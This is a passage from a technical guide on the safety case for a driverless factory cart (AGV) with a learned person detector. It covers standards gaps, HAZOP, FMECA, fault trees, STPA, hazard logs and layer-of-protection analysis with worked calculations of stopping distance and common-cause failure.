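A customer's specification binds suppliers only through their contracts, and another contractor could specify different zones. It still gives the AGV's maker an example of a workable requirement, with a defined area in which the system must find people and a test that somebody else can repeat. The maker should be careful about copying the performance targets, because these systems alert a human operator who may already have seen the person, while the AGV has no driver to notice someone the camera missed.

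### The gaps that the maker has to fill

No standard in the table is legally binding. Technical reports, technical specifications and drafts carry less weight than harmonised standards and mainly help the maker show it followed the best guidance available. The last column lists what the maker of an AGV with a learned detector still has to argue in its safety case.

| Gap | Documents that address it | Legal position | Left to the maker's argument |
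|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | TR 5469 explains the risks; TS 62998-3 guides the development of algorithms from training data; ISO/PAS 8800 covers road vehicles | Guidance only; binding EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are due by August 2028 | Why the images represent the people, clothing, postures and lighting at this site |
| Acceptable error rate | Hourly SIL and PL targets cover hardware faults; the draft IEC 62998-1 sets a minimum probability of a correct decision | Voluntary, and the draft may change | Why the measured rate of missed people is low enough for this cart at this speed |
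| Test method for person detection | ISO 3691-4 uses cylinders; IEC 61496 covers scanners and light curtains; the IEC 62998 series gives general test methods | Voluntary; a presumption of conformity applies only where a standard is harmonised | Which combinations of clothing, posture and background to test, and how many times |
| Uncertainty | The draft IEC 62998-1 covers sensors that report confidence in their output; TR 5469 discusses the limits of testing | Voluntary | What the cart does when the detector is unsure, and how far test results apply to untested conditions |
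| Change after release | TR 5469 warns about continued learning; UL 4600 adds performance indicators | Voluntary, but from January 2027 the EU Machinery Regulation requires the risk assessment to cover intended changes in behaviour | Which changes to the model or the factory require new tests, and who has to notice them |

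## Analysing the hazards of the machine and its learned component

Hazard analysis gives the AGV's maker a basis for decisions that the standards leave open. A team examines the machine part by part, records how it could hurt someone and why, and turns each finding into a design requirement.

Chambers adapted four established methods to the AGV. HAZOP, FMECA and fault trees are used to find hazards and their causes, and the fourth method is used afterwards to count protective layers. The adaptations are research proposals, not HSE policy, so inspectors do not have to accept an analysis just because it follows them.

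### Fixing the operating conditions

The team can do little with a finding such as "glare hides a pallet" until it knows where the AGV will run and when the sun comes in. The workshop paper *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* starts from the accepted point that engineers can demonstrate safety only within a defined scope. An operator of ordinary machinery can react to events outside that scope, but the AGV has nobody on board, so its team has to foresee more of them.

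SACE, a safety process from the University of York, therefore puts three tasks before hazard identification. The team defines what the machine does by itself, describes its surroundings, and writes out the scenarios it will meet. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, sets the scope of a mining study with a table of six headings. For the AGV, the table might begin like this, with invented details.

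| Heading | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| People | Operators, cleaners, maintenance staff, visiting lorry drivers | Members of the public |
| Locations | The manufacturing cell and its loading bay | The yard |
| Equipment | The AGV, other AGVs, pallets, processing machines | Forklift trucks |
| Activities | Collecting, delivering, restarting after a stop, cleaning the sensors | Towing, carrying people |
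| Timeframe | All shifts, in summer and winter light | Power cuts, when only emergency lamps work |
| Known scenarios | Glare, dark overalls, kneeling workers | Deliberate damage to the cart by staff |

The last column deserves the closest reading. If the table excludes forklifts, somebody has to keep them out of the cell. The cart also needs a way to stop when the main lamps fail. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* says that a team will rarely define every scenario. It recommends writing down the assumptions, because someone may need to check throughout the machine's life that they still hold.

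Software can help search the edges of the operating conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, gave two language models a description of a simulated robot, its room and its safety requirements. One model proposed difficult obstacle layouts and the other criticised them. The robot then attempted each of 512 layouts 50 times. It completed fewer runs than in randomly generated layouts, and did worst with a dense cluster of obstacles near its starting point. In one such layout it had 89 collisions in 50 runs. The AGV's team might therefore look at what happens when staff leave pallets around the charging point. But the simulated obstacles stood still and the room contained no people, so this kind of search would not show how the AGV behaves around a worker who changes direction.

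### HAZOP and its new guide words

Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). A team from several disciplines takes one part of a plant at a time, picks a property such as flow, and combines it with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "reverse flow", the team asks what could push liquid back up the pipe, what would happen then, what already prevents it and what other safeguards the plant needs. Using a fixed list makes the team less likely to discuss only the accidents they already had in mind.

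The old guide words still suit much of the AGV. "More speed" and "no braking" are obvious things to discuss, but "more image" is not, and none of the old words would readily lead a team to consider a camera that works perfectly while the model misinterprets the image. Chambers adds guide words for this, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". The row for the shiny floor is shown below, slightly condensed.

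| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part of the system | Navigation |
| Property | Sensor input |
| Guide word | Misinterpretation |
| Deviation | The AGV takes a reflective floor for open space |
| Possible causes | Glare; a sensor drifting out of calibration |
| Consequences | Collision with a structure or a person; production stops |
| Existing safeguards | Remote override by a person; emergency stop buttons |
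| Recommended action | Check sensor data in real time; test in all likely surroundings |

The row is a good start, but a team at a real factory would have to take it further. Both named safeguards depend on a person noticing the mistake before the cart arrives. "Test in all likely surroundings" has no end point, so the team would need specific tests that a technician can do and sign off, such as "test at the south door at 8 a.m. in December with the floor wet".

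An example of "overconfidence" is the cart misjudging a gap and attempting a risky manoeuvre. For "drift", Chambers recommends adaptive control, among other measures. A maker should consider adaptive control carefully, because in the EU a safety function that keeps learning after sale needs assessment by a notified body.

### York's guide words for perception

Chambers's worksheet also uses "bias amplification" and "generalisation failure" as guide words. These describe why a model goes wrong. Either could make the machine fail to detect the same person on the factory floor, so a team could easily record one hazard several times under different names.

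*Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, by John Molloy and John McDermid of the University of York, avoids this by starting with the detector's output. They kept most of the original HAZOP guide words, gave them new meanings and added "intermittent". The AGV examples here are illustrations.

| Guide word | Meaning for a detector | Example for the AGV |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Misses a worker in dark overalls |
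| As well as | Reports something that is not there | Reports a person reflected in a machine guard |
| Other than | Puts an object in the wrong class | Classes a kneeling worker as a sack |
| Reverse | Gets a direction or sign wrong | Reports an approaching worker as walking away |
| Late | Detects too late for safe behaviour | Reports a worker only when the cart can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | Detects in some images and not in others | Loses and regains a worker who walks behind racking |

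"Late" detection can be defined as a distance. A cart moving at 1.5 metres per second that takes 0.4 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 metre per second squared travels about 1.7 metres before it stops. While the cart is stopping, a worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about another 3 metres. The detector is therefore late if it first reports the worker less than about 4.8 metres away.

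Molloy and McDermid illustrate "late" and "intermittent" with the Uber crash in Arizona. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg and identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not properly predict that she was crossing the road. A team that studies the detector alone could miss that losing this record made the changing classifications more dangerous, so the York method requires an analysis of the whole vehicle before it examines the detector in written scenarios.

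The two sets of words work best together. York's words fit the guide word column because they describe what a witness or a log could record. Most of Chambers's words fit the column for causes. "Drift" and "overconfidence" are also useful as guide words, since the York list has no equivalent and a team might otherwise consider only the model as delivered.

### FMECA and the trouble with multiplied scores

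In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), the team lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effect of each failure on the machine. It then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and teams usually deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

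Chambers scores four failures in a worksheet. In the first row, the vision system misreads its surroundings because of unfamiliar lighting or an unusual pose, and the AGV fails to detect a person in its path. The present controls are human monitoring and basic visual alarms. Chambers recommends wider testing and software that detects abnormal sensor data.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
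|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Path planning fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Malicious attack on sensor input | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The attack has the highest possible severity but ranks last, below a planning failure whose listed effects include longer journeys. Raising the attack's occurrence score from 2 to 3 would increase its product to 240 and move it to second place, but nobody can estimate the frequency of attacks on a factory cart accurately enough to choose between those two scores.

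The calculation is flawed because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not twice as bad, so multiplying the scores produces a number with no clear meaning. A trivial fault that scores 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 10 for detection also comes to 160, the same as the attack. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* calls the technique "seriously flawed" for these reasons. American and German car industry bodies dropped the multiplied score from their joint handbook in 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number*. They replaced it with a table that rates each combination of scores as high, medium or low priority.

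The AGV's team can keep Chambers's rows and sort them by severity first, so that it makes a decision on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of the failure's product. It should also split the planning row, because the erratic movement listed there could hurt someone but a longer journey would not.

Learned components are also hard to assess with methods such as FMECA. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that engineers designed these methods for defects in components, and that they do not cover how a whole system behaves. The maker can measure how fast a brake pad wears out, but the vision system's rate of misreading depends on the lighting and on who is at work, so an occurrence score of 5 might be about right for the day shift and far too low at night. FMECA remains useful for the brakes, wiring and lens, but serves mainly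 as a checklist for the detector.

### Fault trees and shared causes

In a fault tree, the team works in the opposite direction, starting with the accident and asking what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events. They join the causes with "or" where one is enough and with "and" where several must happen together. Chambers starts with the AGV hitting a person or object and works down through failures of obstacle detection, path planning and control to 11 basic causes, such as concept drift and algorithmic blind spots.

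One of the 11, insufficient or biased training data, appears in two branches. The branches are therefore not independent, and any calculation that assumes they are will be wrong. Chambers gives no probabilities for the tree, but an invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the detector misses a person on one approach in 100, the planner picks a route through that person's position on one approach in 100, and a collision requires both failures. If the failures are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 approaches. If neither model was trained on night-shift scenes and that gap accounts for half of each model's failures, they coincide about once in 200 approaches, or 50 times as often.

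If either failure alone would cause the collision, ignoring their shared cause makes the estimate too high. Adding the two failure probabilities gives about two collisions in 100 approaches, when the true figure is 1.5. The dangerous mistake is relying on two learned components to back each other up when they share their data.

Chambers gives the repeated cause the same label in both places, which lets an engineer count it once. Teams also need to look for shared causes behind events with different names. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists common cause analysis as a separate method for finding such causes, which include human errors, manufacturing defects and outside events. For the AGV, a shared cause could be one contractor who labelled the images for both models.

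The tree has a branch for hardware and "crossover" faults, which Chambers did not analyse. A real team would have to fill it in, because a dirty lens or a loose camera bracket can make a good model miss people. Chambers concluded that most of the AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms, but an analysis that left out hardware would almost inevitably reach that conclusion.

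### STPA: accidents in which nothing fails

HAZOP, FMECA and fault trees all look for something that deviates or breaks. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents that do not fit this pattern, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the sensors and the software both behaved as designed. As the lander came down, its legs unfolded and the movement produced brief false signals from the landing sensors. Engineers expected these signals but had not mentioned them in the software requirements, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

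System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents like this by treating safety as a matter of control. It has four steps, which for the AGV might run as follows:

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the AGV moves while a person is too close for it to stop.
2. Draw the control structure. A supervisor gives jobs to the AI controller, the controller commands the motor and brakes, and the camera, LiDAR and wheel sensors send information back.
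3. Examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step always considers the same four possibilities. For the command to brake, they might be:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not brake when a person is in the cart's path |
| Given | The controller brakes hard with a tall, loose load while a person is walking alongside |
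| Wrong time | The controller brakes after the person is already within stopping distance |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brake while a person is still in front of the cart |

A driverless cart can injure someone even when its detector and controller both work as specified. For example, a worker steps in front of the cart and it stops. The worker then kneels against the bumper to pick up a dropped part and is now below the camera's field of view. The detector correctly finds nobody in the image, so the controller follows its rule to set off when the image is clear, and the cart drives into the worker. Better training data would not help, because the worker is not in the image. The safety requirement has to apply to the whole cart. After stopping for a person, it must stay still until a sensor that covers the floor up to the bumper shows that the space is empty, or until someone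 standing at the cart presses a reset button.

A remote reset would create its own hazard. In their mining study, Hassall and colleagues note that when several driverless trucks have stopped, a controller might restart the wrong one. The same could happen with a fleet of AGVs.

In this example, a person wrote the restart rule. If the controller had learned when to restart, the team could not read the rule and would have to look for unsafe commands in simulation or on a test floor. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts the method to learned controllers.

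A laser scanner might well stop the cart before it touched the kneeling worker. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record the unsafe command anyway, because STPA covers the worst case and the safeguard might not work. They also report that in every comparison they know of, analysts using STPA found all the accident causes found with older methods and many more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed the method, so a buyer should look for other evidence too. The cost is hard to judge for a small firm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) praises a Google pilot of STPA on computer services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. A company that makes one type of cart may not be able to spare two engineers.

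Molloy and McDermid see merit in STPA for a whole vehicle but prefer HAZOP for sensing, because a detector mostly passes on information and gives few commands. This division is sensible for the AGV, since STPA revealed the restart hazard but would have been a clumsy way to list all the camera's possible errors.

### A comparison in three mining workshops

Hassall and colleagues tested four methods in 2021 at one-day workshops, each with eight or nine participants from the mining industry. The workshops covered driverless haul trucks, an automated longwall coal-cutting machine and a remotely controlled coal processing plant. Participants used FMECA, STPA, HAZID (a facilitated discussion of what could go wrong) and SAfER (which examines how people choose what to do in normal and abnormal situations), and rated each method out of five.

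| Method | Ease of learning | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |

The researchers concluded that no method was effective alone and that combining methods, or parts of them, would probably work better. Participants found HAZID familiar and suited to a broad first look, but found FMECA hard to apply to people working with machines. Several liked the STPA control diagram because drawing it together helped the team agree on how the system worked.

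The ratings do not support a ranking. The haul truck group's final survey is missing, so each average is based on at most nine people's answers. If one of eight people had rated a method two points higher throughout, its average would have risen by 0.25, almost the entire gap between first and last place for effectiveness. Every workshop also took the methods in the same order, from HAZID in the morning to STPA in mid-afternoon, by which time the participants had already discussed the same hazards three times. The ratings also record only opinions, and a count of the serious hazards each method found or missed would have been more useful. The researchers observed that all four methods produced similar information.

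Their wider review of published comparisons, which kept 20 of more than 600 papers, also found mixed results. These findings are less favourable to STPA than the *STPA Handbook* is, and they give the AGV's maker some freedom in choosing methods. A reasonable plan is to draw the control diagram, use STPA on the commands, run a HAZOP with York's guide words on the detector, apply FMECA to the hardware, and draw a fault tree for the worst accident to look for shared causes.

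### What goes into the hazard log

Several methods will produce overlapping worksheets, so the team needs to combine them in a single hazard log. The log links each hazard to its causes, its controls and a requirement that somebody can check. Three entries for the AGV might look like this.

| Hazard | Causes | Controls | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart drives towards a worker in dark overalls | Few training images of dark clothing; dim lamps at night | Laser scanner; speed limit | Detector reports a person in the site's darkest overalls, standing, bending or kneeling, at 5 metres or more under night lighting |
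| Cart takes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone | Low sun through the south door; sensor out of calibration | Laser scanner; blind on the door | Cart stops if camera and LiDAR disagree about whether the way is clear |
| Cart sets off against a kneeling worker | Camera cannot cover the floor by the bumper; restart rule relies on the camera alone | None yet | Cart stays still until a floor-level sensor shows a clear space or someone at the cart resets it |

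The 5 metres in the first entry comes from the stopping calculation, rounded up. If the employer later raises the speed limit, the maker can use the log to find which requirement has to change. The entry does not yet specify what share of people the detector must find, because that share depends on how much the scanner can be trusted. The scanner is a control in two of the three entries, so when the maker chooses and tests the protective layers, it also has to examine how the scanner could fail.

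Each entry in the hazard log needs an owner, a status and the assumptions behind it, such as that the blind on the south door stays down in winter. The log should also keep the hazards the team decided to accept and record the reasons, because a British employer may need that record if HSE prosecutes. The requirements in the log later become claims in the safety argument.

### How a poor analysis reveals itself

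A reviewer can often spot a weak analysis without knowing much about the machine. Leveson and Thomas list common mistakes, several of which are visible in the wording. "Brake failure" in a list of hazards is a cause, and a team that starts there will probably overlook hazards that can occur with working brakes, such as the AGV setting off when it shouldn't. "The AGV moves unsafely" is too vague for a designer to know what to prevent. Leveson and Thomas also suggest regrouping any list of more than about ten top-level hazards, because a long list makes it harder to notice what is missing.

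Other signs are specific to learned components. One is a causes column that lists "insufficient training data" in every row without saying which data are missing, so nobody could collect them. Another is the same safeguard repeated across rows, especially "operator intervenes" on a vehicle that nobody is monitoring. Risk scores that all fall just below the company's threshold for action suggest that someone chose the result before scoring the risks. If the log contains no hazard in which every part works as designed, the team has probably looked only for faults.

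One of the mining participants remarked that the quality of a HAZID is limited by who is in the room. For the AGV, the group should include a safety engineer, someone who trained the model and someone from the night shift, who is probably the only one who knows that people kneel in front of the cart to pick up dropped parts.

Language models can now draft these analyses, so a neat worksheet is weaker evidence of careful thought than it used to be. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) creates a slot for each of the four types of unsafe command, so the model cannot skip one unnoticed. However, the model can still fill every slot with plausible text without any information about the factory. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives human analysts a formal structure for accident scenarios, which reviewers can use to find gaps. A simpler check is to show a few entries to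 people who work on the factory floor and ask whether they have seen these events happen, and what else they have seen that is missing from the log.

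## Choosing protective layers and testing their independence

The hazard log relies on the laser scanner for two of its three hazards and does not specify how many people the camera detector must find. Both points depend on which device stops the cart when someone is in the way. The maker can use a conventional device such as a safety laser scanner, a learned detector, or both. This choice affects the cost of the safety case more than any other because it determines how much the maker has to prove about the trained model.

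### Who stops the cart

In the first design, the AI steers and sets the speed, and the scanner cuts the drive and applies the brakes whenever anything enters a zone ahead of the cart. The safety argument then does not depend on the AI, and the maker can buy a scanner whose performance level is already certified. The maker still has to prove that the zone is long enough, that the brakes can hold the heaviest load, and that the AI cannot interfere with the stop.

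Interference can be hard to spot. Many scanners use a long zone at high speed and a short one at low speed. If the scanner gets the cart's speed from the AI controller, an error in the controller can shorten the zone while the cart is at full speed. The speed signal should come from separate sensors on the wheels.

This design slows the cart. The scanner cannot distinguish a person from the corner of a pallet, so the cart stops for both, and in a narrow aisle it may have to crawl to keep the racking out of its zone. The scanner also has blind spots because it usually sweeps a flat plane near the floor. In KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025), Jean-Christophe Blaise of the French safety institute INRS warns that safety scanners cannot cover every conceivable situation, and adds that the machines' safety still depends heavily on organisational measures, such as keeping the area clear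 and training staff.

The second design uses the learned detector where the scanner is weak. If the camera only slows the cart early, so that the scanner rarely has to intervene, the maker can leave the camera out of the safety argument. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, kept a LiDAR obstacle stop running on their robot but left it out of their safety argument because they had not established its reliability or independence.

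If the camera has to detect people whom the scanner would miss, such as someone leaning over a workbench, the maker must prove how well it does so, but only for those postures and places. Either device should be able to stop the cart, and neither should be able to cancel the other's stop. If the camera can override the scanner because it has classified an obstacle as a sack, the design then relies on AI. Letting either device stop the cart causes more needless stops, because each adds its own false alarms.

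Relying on AI alone gives the best performance, because the cart can steer round people, ignore harmless objects and do without a scanner. But the maker then has to prove everything about the detector, including how it performs with every kind of clothing, posture and lighting on the site. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise concludes that conventional standards are not enough for this, and recommends a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe and uncertainty remains. This design is a poor choice for an indoor cart that could carry a scanner, since British law would require the owner to justify leaving the scanner out. It is easier to justify for a farm vehicle, because crops and dust might trigger a scanner constantly.

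### How far the cart travels before it stops

Every design has to detect people far enough away for the cart to stop. The stopping distance is the speed multiplied by the response time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. The hazard analysis assumed a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. Suppose tests with a full load show that the cart achieves 1.5 metres per second squared. At a speed of 1.5 metres per second and with a response time of 0.4 seconds, it would travel 0.60 metres before the brakes act and 0.75 metres while braking, for a stopping distance of 1.35 metres.

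If a learned detector needs another 0.2 seconds to process its images, the cart travels a further 0.30 metres, which brings its stopping distance to 1.65 metres. To stop within the original distance, it would have to travel at about 1.3 metres per second, 13 per cent slower, on every journey.

The hazard analysis also included the worker's own approach at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed in ISO 13855. That standard covers the positioning of protective equipment and adds an allowance for how far a body can reach past the sensor. With the stronger braking, the cart takes 1.4 seconds to stop and the worker covers 2.24 metres, so the detector must report the worker at least 3.59 metres away instead of 4.8, before any allowance. The slower detector takes 0.2 seconds longer, which raises the distance by 0.62 metres to 4.21 metres.

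Lowering the speed shortens the stopping distance more than a faster processor would. At half the speed, with the original response time, the cart stops in 0.49 metres.

### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates whether a design has enough protective layers. Chemical companies including Dow developed it in the 1990s, according to *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020). British fuel depots adopted it after a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield in December 2005 and the vapour exploded. Chambers, who later analysed the AGV, helped review the depots' studies.

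The analyst starts with an event that could lead to harm and estimates how many times a year it happens. Each protective layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The analyst multiplies the event's yearly frequency by the PFD of every layer to get the frequency of the accident, then compares the result with a target.

For hardware, the PFD is roughly the yearly rate of hidden dangerous failures multiplied by half the time in years between tests. A scanner that fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and that a technician tests every year, has a PFD of 0.01. More frequent tests lower the figure because failures stay hidden for less time. The formula does not work for a learned detector, which misses a certain share of people from the day it enters service. Testing the detector every month would not change that share.

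Chambers worked through two scenarios for the AGV.

| | Drift causes a navigation error | A person unexpectedly enters the path |
|---|---|---|
| Starting frequency | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
| First layer | AI anomaly detector puts the cart into a safe state: 0.1 | AI anomaly detector: 0.1 |
| Second layer | Operator's remote override: 0.1 | Safety laser scanners: 0.01 |
| Third layer | Separate LiDAR collision avoidance: 0.01 | Separate LiDAR collision avoidance: 0.01 |
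| Fourth layer | Hard-wired emergency stop button: 0.1 | Barriers or fencing: 0.1 |
| Accident frequency | 1 in a million a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Target | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |

Both results are ten times better than the target. That margin equals the risk reduction from one layer with a PFD of 0.1, so the conclusion changes if one such layer should not have been credited.

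The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of one another and of the event that started the sequence. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives two further rules. Each layer must be able to prevent the accident on its own, which means it has to "detect – think – do", and the owner must hold documents that prove it can. An alarm is therefore only part of a layer, which must also include somebody who hears the alarm, understands it and can stop the cart in time.

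### Testing the drift scenario

Chambers comments on the independence of each layer in the AGV worksheet and concludes that "independence of protection layers cannot be assumed", but the worksheet's PFDs still give every layer full credit. The recalculations below show how the drift scenario changes as its layers lose that credit one after another. These recalculations are not Chambers's and have no standing with HSE.

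| Assumption | Accident frequency | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 1 in a million a year | Ten times better |
| The anomaly detector earns no credit | 1 in 100,000 a year | Exactly on target |
| The two operator layers also count as one | 1 in 10,000 a year | Ten times worse |
| The operator layers earn no credit at all | 1 in 1,000 a year | 100 times worse |

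Chambers notes that the anomaly detector could fail together with the main AI if developers trained both on similar data. In this scenario the surroundings have drifted away from the training data, so a detector trained on similar data is probably affected too. Chambers and Pearson (2011) explain a related rule for fuel depots in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*. If a control system failure starts the event, an alarm in the same system earns no credit. The anomaly detector is inside the AGV, so the maker would have to show that the detector has its own data, sensors and processor before claiming a PFD of 0.1.

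The remote override and the emergency stop button both need a person to notice that the cart has gone wrong. If the same operator is responsible for both, a moment's inattention defeats both layers. Even two operators may not be independent. Chambers and Pearson describe a depot that gave each of two operators an error rate of one in 1,000 and multiplied the two rates to get one in a million. Human factors specialists objected that colleagues on the same site influence each other, and British guidance suggests that the second check may add little or nothing.

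The operators may also deserve no credit. Chambers explained in 2016 that HSE would refuse it if the operator relied on the control system's own sensor, acted through another layer's equipment or had other demands on their time. A supervisor who watches six carts through the carts' own cameras would probably fail on all three counts. An operator who needs two seconds to notice the error and press the button also lets the cart travel another 3 metres. That might be acceptable if the cart is drifting slowly off its route, but it's too late to protect someone 2 metres away.

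All four layers also depend on the same brakes. Chambers and Pearson give the equivalent example of a fuel tank with two separate alarms that rely on one valve, so a stuck valve defeats both. If the AGV's brakes failed once in 10,000 demands, those failures alone would use up the whole target, even if nothing else ever failed. The usual remedy is a spring-applied brake that engages when the power goes off, with a second brake if the first is not reliable enough.

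The worksheet covers only one cause, but glare, a knocked sensor or an attack on the network could also send the AGV the wrong way. In 2020 Chambers showed why analysts should add the risks from such causes together. In an example with five ways to overfill a fuel tank, no single cause required more than a SIL 1 shutdown system, but the five together required SIL 2. If five causes each led to an AGV accident once in 100,000 years, the total would be five times the target.

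The first scenario's target is ten times less strict than the second's, apparently because the worksheet describes the cart hitting an object. But the worksheet's heading mentions people, and a cart that has lost its way could hit either, so the target needs review. Against the stricter target, the first scenario has no margin even with full credit for every layer.

### Testing the scenario with a person

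The second scenario assumes that somebody unexpectedly enters the cart's path once in ten years. That rate might suit a fenced cell, but the AGV shares its floor with people all day. If someone steps into its path 250 times a year, about once every working day, the same four layers give 2.5 accidents in 10,000 years, which is 250 times the target.

If the worksheet's 0.1 a year is the frequency with which the AI controller fails to stop for people, then with 250 entries a year it assumes that the controller deals correctly with 2,499 people out of 2,500. That is a large claim about a learned component, and the worksheet gives no evidence for it. In the process industry, according to Chambers and Pearson, an ordinary control system can be credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most. That rule does not bind machinery makers, but applying it here would leave 25 entries a year in which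 the controller fails to stop, and a result 25 times the target.

If the 250 entries are people who walked onto the route despite the barriers, the count already includes their effect, so crediting the barriers again counts the same protection twice. Removing that credit makes the result ten times worse.

However, multiplying 250 entries a year by a PFD exaggerates the danger from a scanner that breaks. The calculation is right for a device that misses a fixed share of people, such as a camera that fails to recognise one crouching worker in 100. A scanner that breaks once in 50 years would expose roughly one person in that time before someone discovered the fault, whereas 250 entries multiplied by 0.01 implies 2.5 exposed people every year. The maker should therefore use the hourly failure rates behind performance levels to account for broken hardware, and a measured miss rate to account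 for people whom a working sensor does not detect. Chambers's single figure of 0.01 for the scanner does not separate the two. The result of 250 times the target is a reason to redo the analysis with real counts from the factory floor, and should not be used as a forecast of injuries.

### Common causes and real diversity

Engineers call a single fault that disables several layers a common cause. For conventional hardware, they often assume that a fixed percentage of failures have a common cause, and Ding and colleagues cite 10 per cent as a conservative value. If two scanners each have a PFD of 0.01 and fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures affect both scanners, they both fail on about 11 demands in 10,000. In the second AGV scenario, the laser scanners and the LiDAR both depend on reflected laser light. If 10 per cent of their failures had a common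 cause, that alone would push Chambers's original result slightly over its target.

The overlap can be larger for learned components. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately over the same road scenes in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* and recorded which objects each found. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera missed 18.7 per cent of objects and the LiDAR missed 15.6 per cent. If these misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9 per cent of the time, but they did so 5.2 per cent of the time. When the camera missed an object, the LiDAR also missed it in 28 per cent of cases, almost twice its overall rate.

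These percentages do not apply to a factory, because the objects included traffic cones and partly hidden cars, and the researchers counted an object as missed if a detector put it in the wrong place. The pattern is still relevant to the AGV, because some objects are hard for any sensor to find. The AGV needs its second layer to detect the objects that the first layer misses, and the second layer will miss more of these than its average miss rate suggests. Adding the second sensor was still worthwhile, since the two sensors together missed a third as many objects as the LiDAR alone.

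Using different suppliers does not guarantee independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this in 1986, when programmers at two universities wrote the same program separately and their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding tools in three programming languages. Across a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

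Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131 in a million tests. Independent programs with the same average failure rate would have produced a wrong majority less than once in a million tests. An AGV specification could be ambiguous in a similar way if its definition of "person" doesn't mention kneeling. Two suppliers who receive that definition could train quite different models that both miss the same kneeling worker.

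Shared surroundings or a shared mounting can also make two sensors fail together, even if they work on different principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) classifies faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar by whether they originate in hardware, the environment, calibration, software or a combination. Heat can upset the calibration of both LiDAR and radar. On the AGV, one knock from a pallet truck could move a camera and a LiDAR that share a bracket, and steam from a process could obscure the view of both. Possenti and colleagues also note that software merging data from several sensors can hide the decline of one without identifying it. The AGV may then run for months on one good sensor even though its safety case relies on two.

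Real diversity therefore means that the layers differ in whatever could make them fail together. The AGV's maker should trace each layer from the sensor to the wheels and list what it shares with the others:

- the physical principle, such as reflected light;
- the training images, the people who labelled them and the definition of a person;
- the power supply, processor, clock and mounting bracket;
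- the technician who cleans, adjusts and tests the sensors;
- the brakes.

The maker can then test the list by deliberately creating each shared fault. A technician can loosen the bracket, cut the common power supply or fill the aisle with steam, and check that at least one layer still stops the cart. Possenti and colleagues have released free software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data, which allows similar tests without a vehicle. They demonstrated it on road recordings, so the AGV's team would need to use recordings from its own site. If the maker cannot remove a shared element, it should count the two layers that depend on it as one.

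An AI controller and a safety scanner with no trained model are the simplest pair of layers for the AGV and, by this standard, one of the strongest. The scanner shares no data or definitions with the controller, and it can have its own power, wiring and brake circuit. A second neural network on the same computer would share almost all of these with the controller.

### Where stopping is not safe

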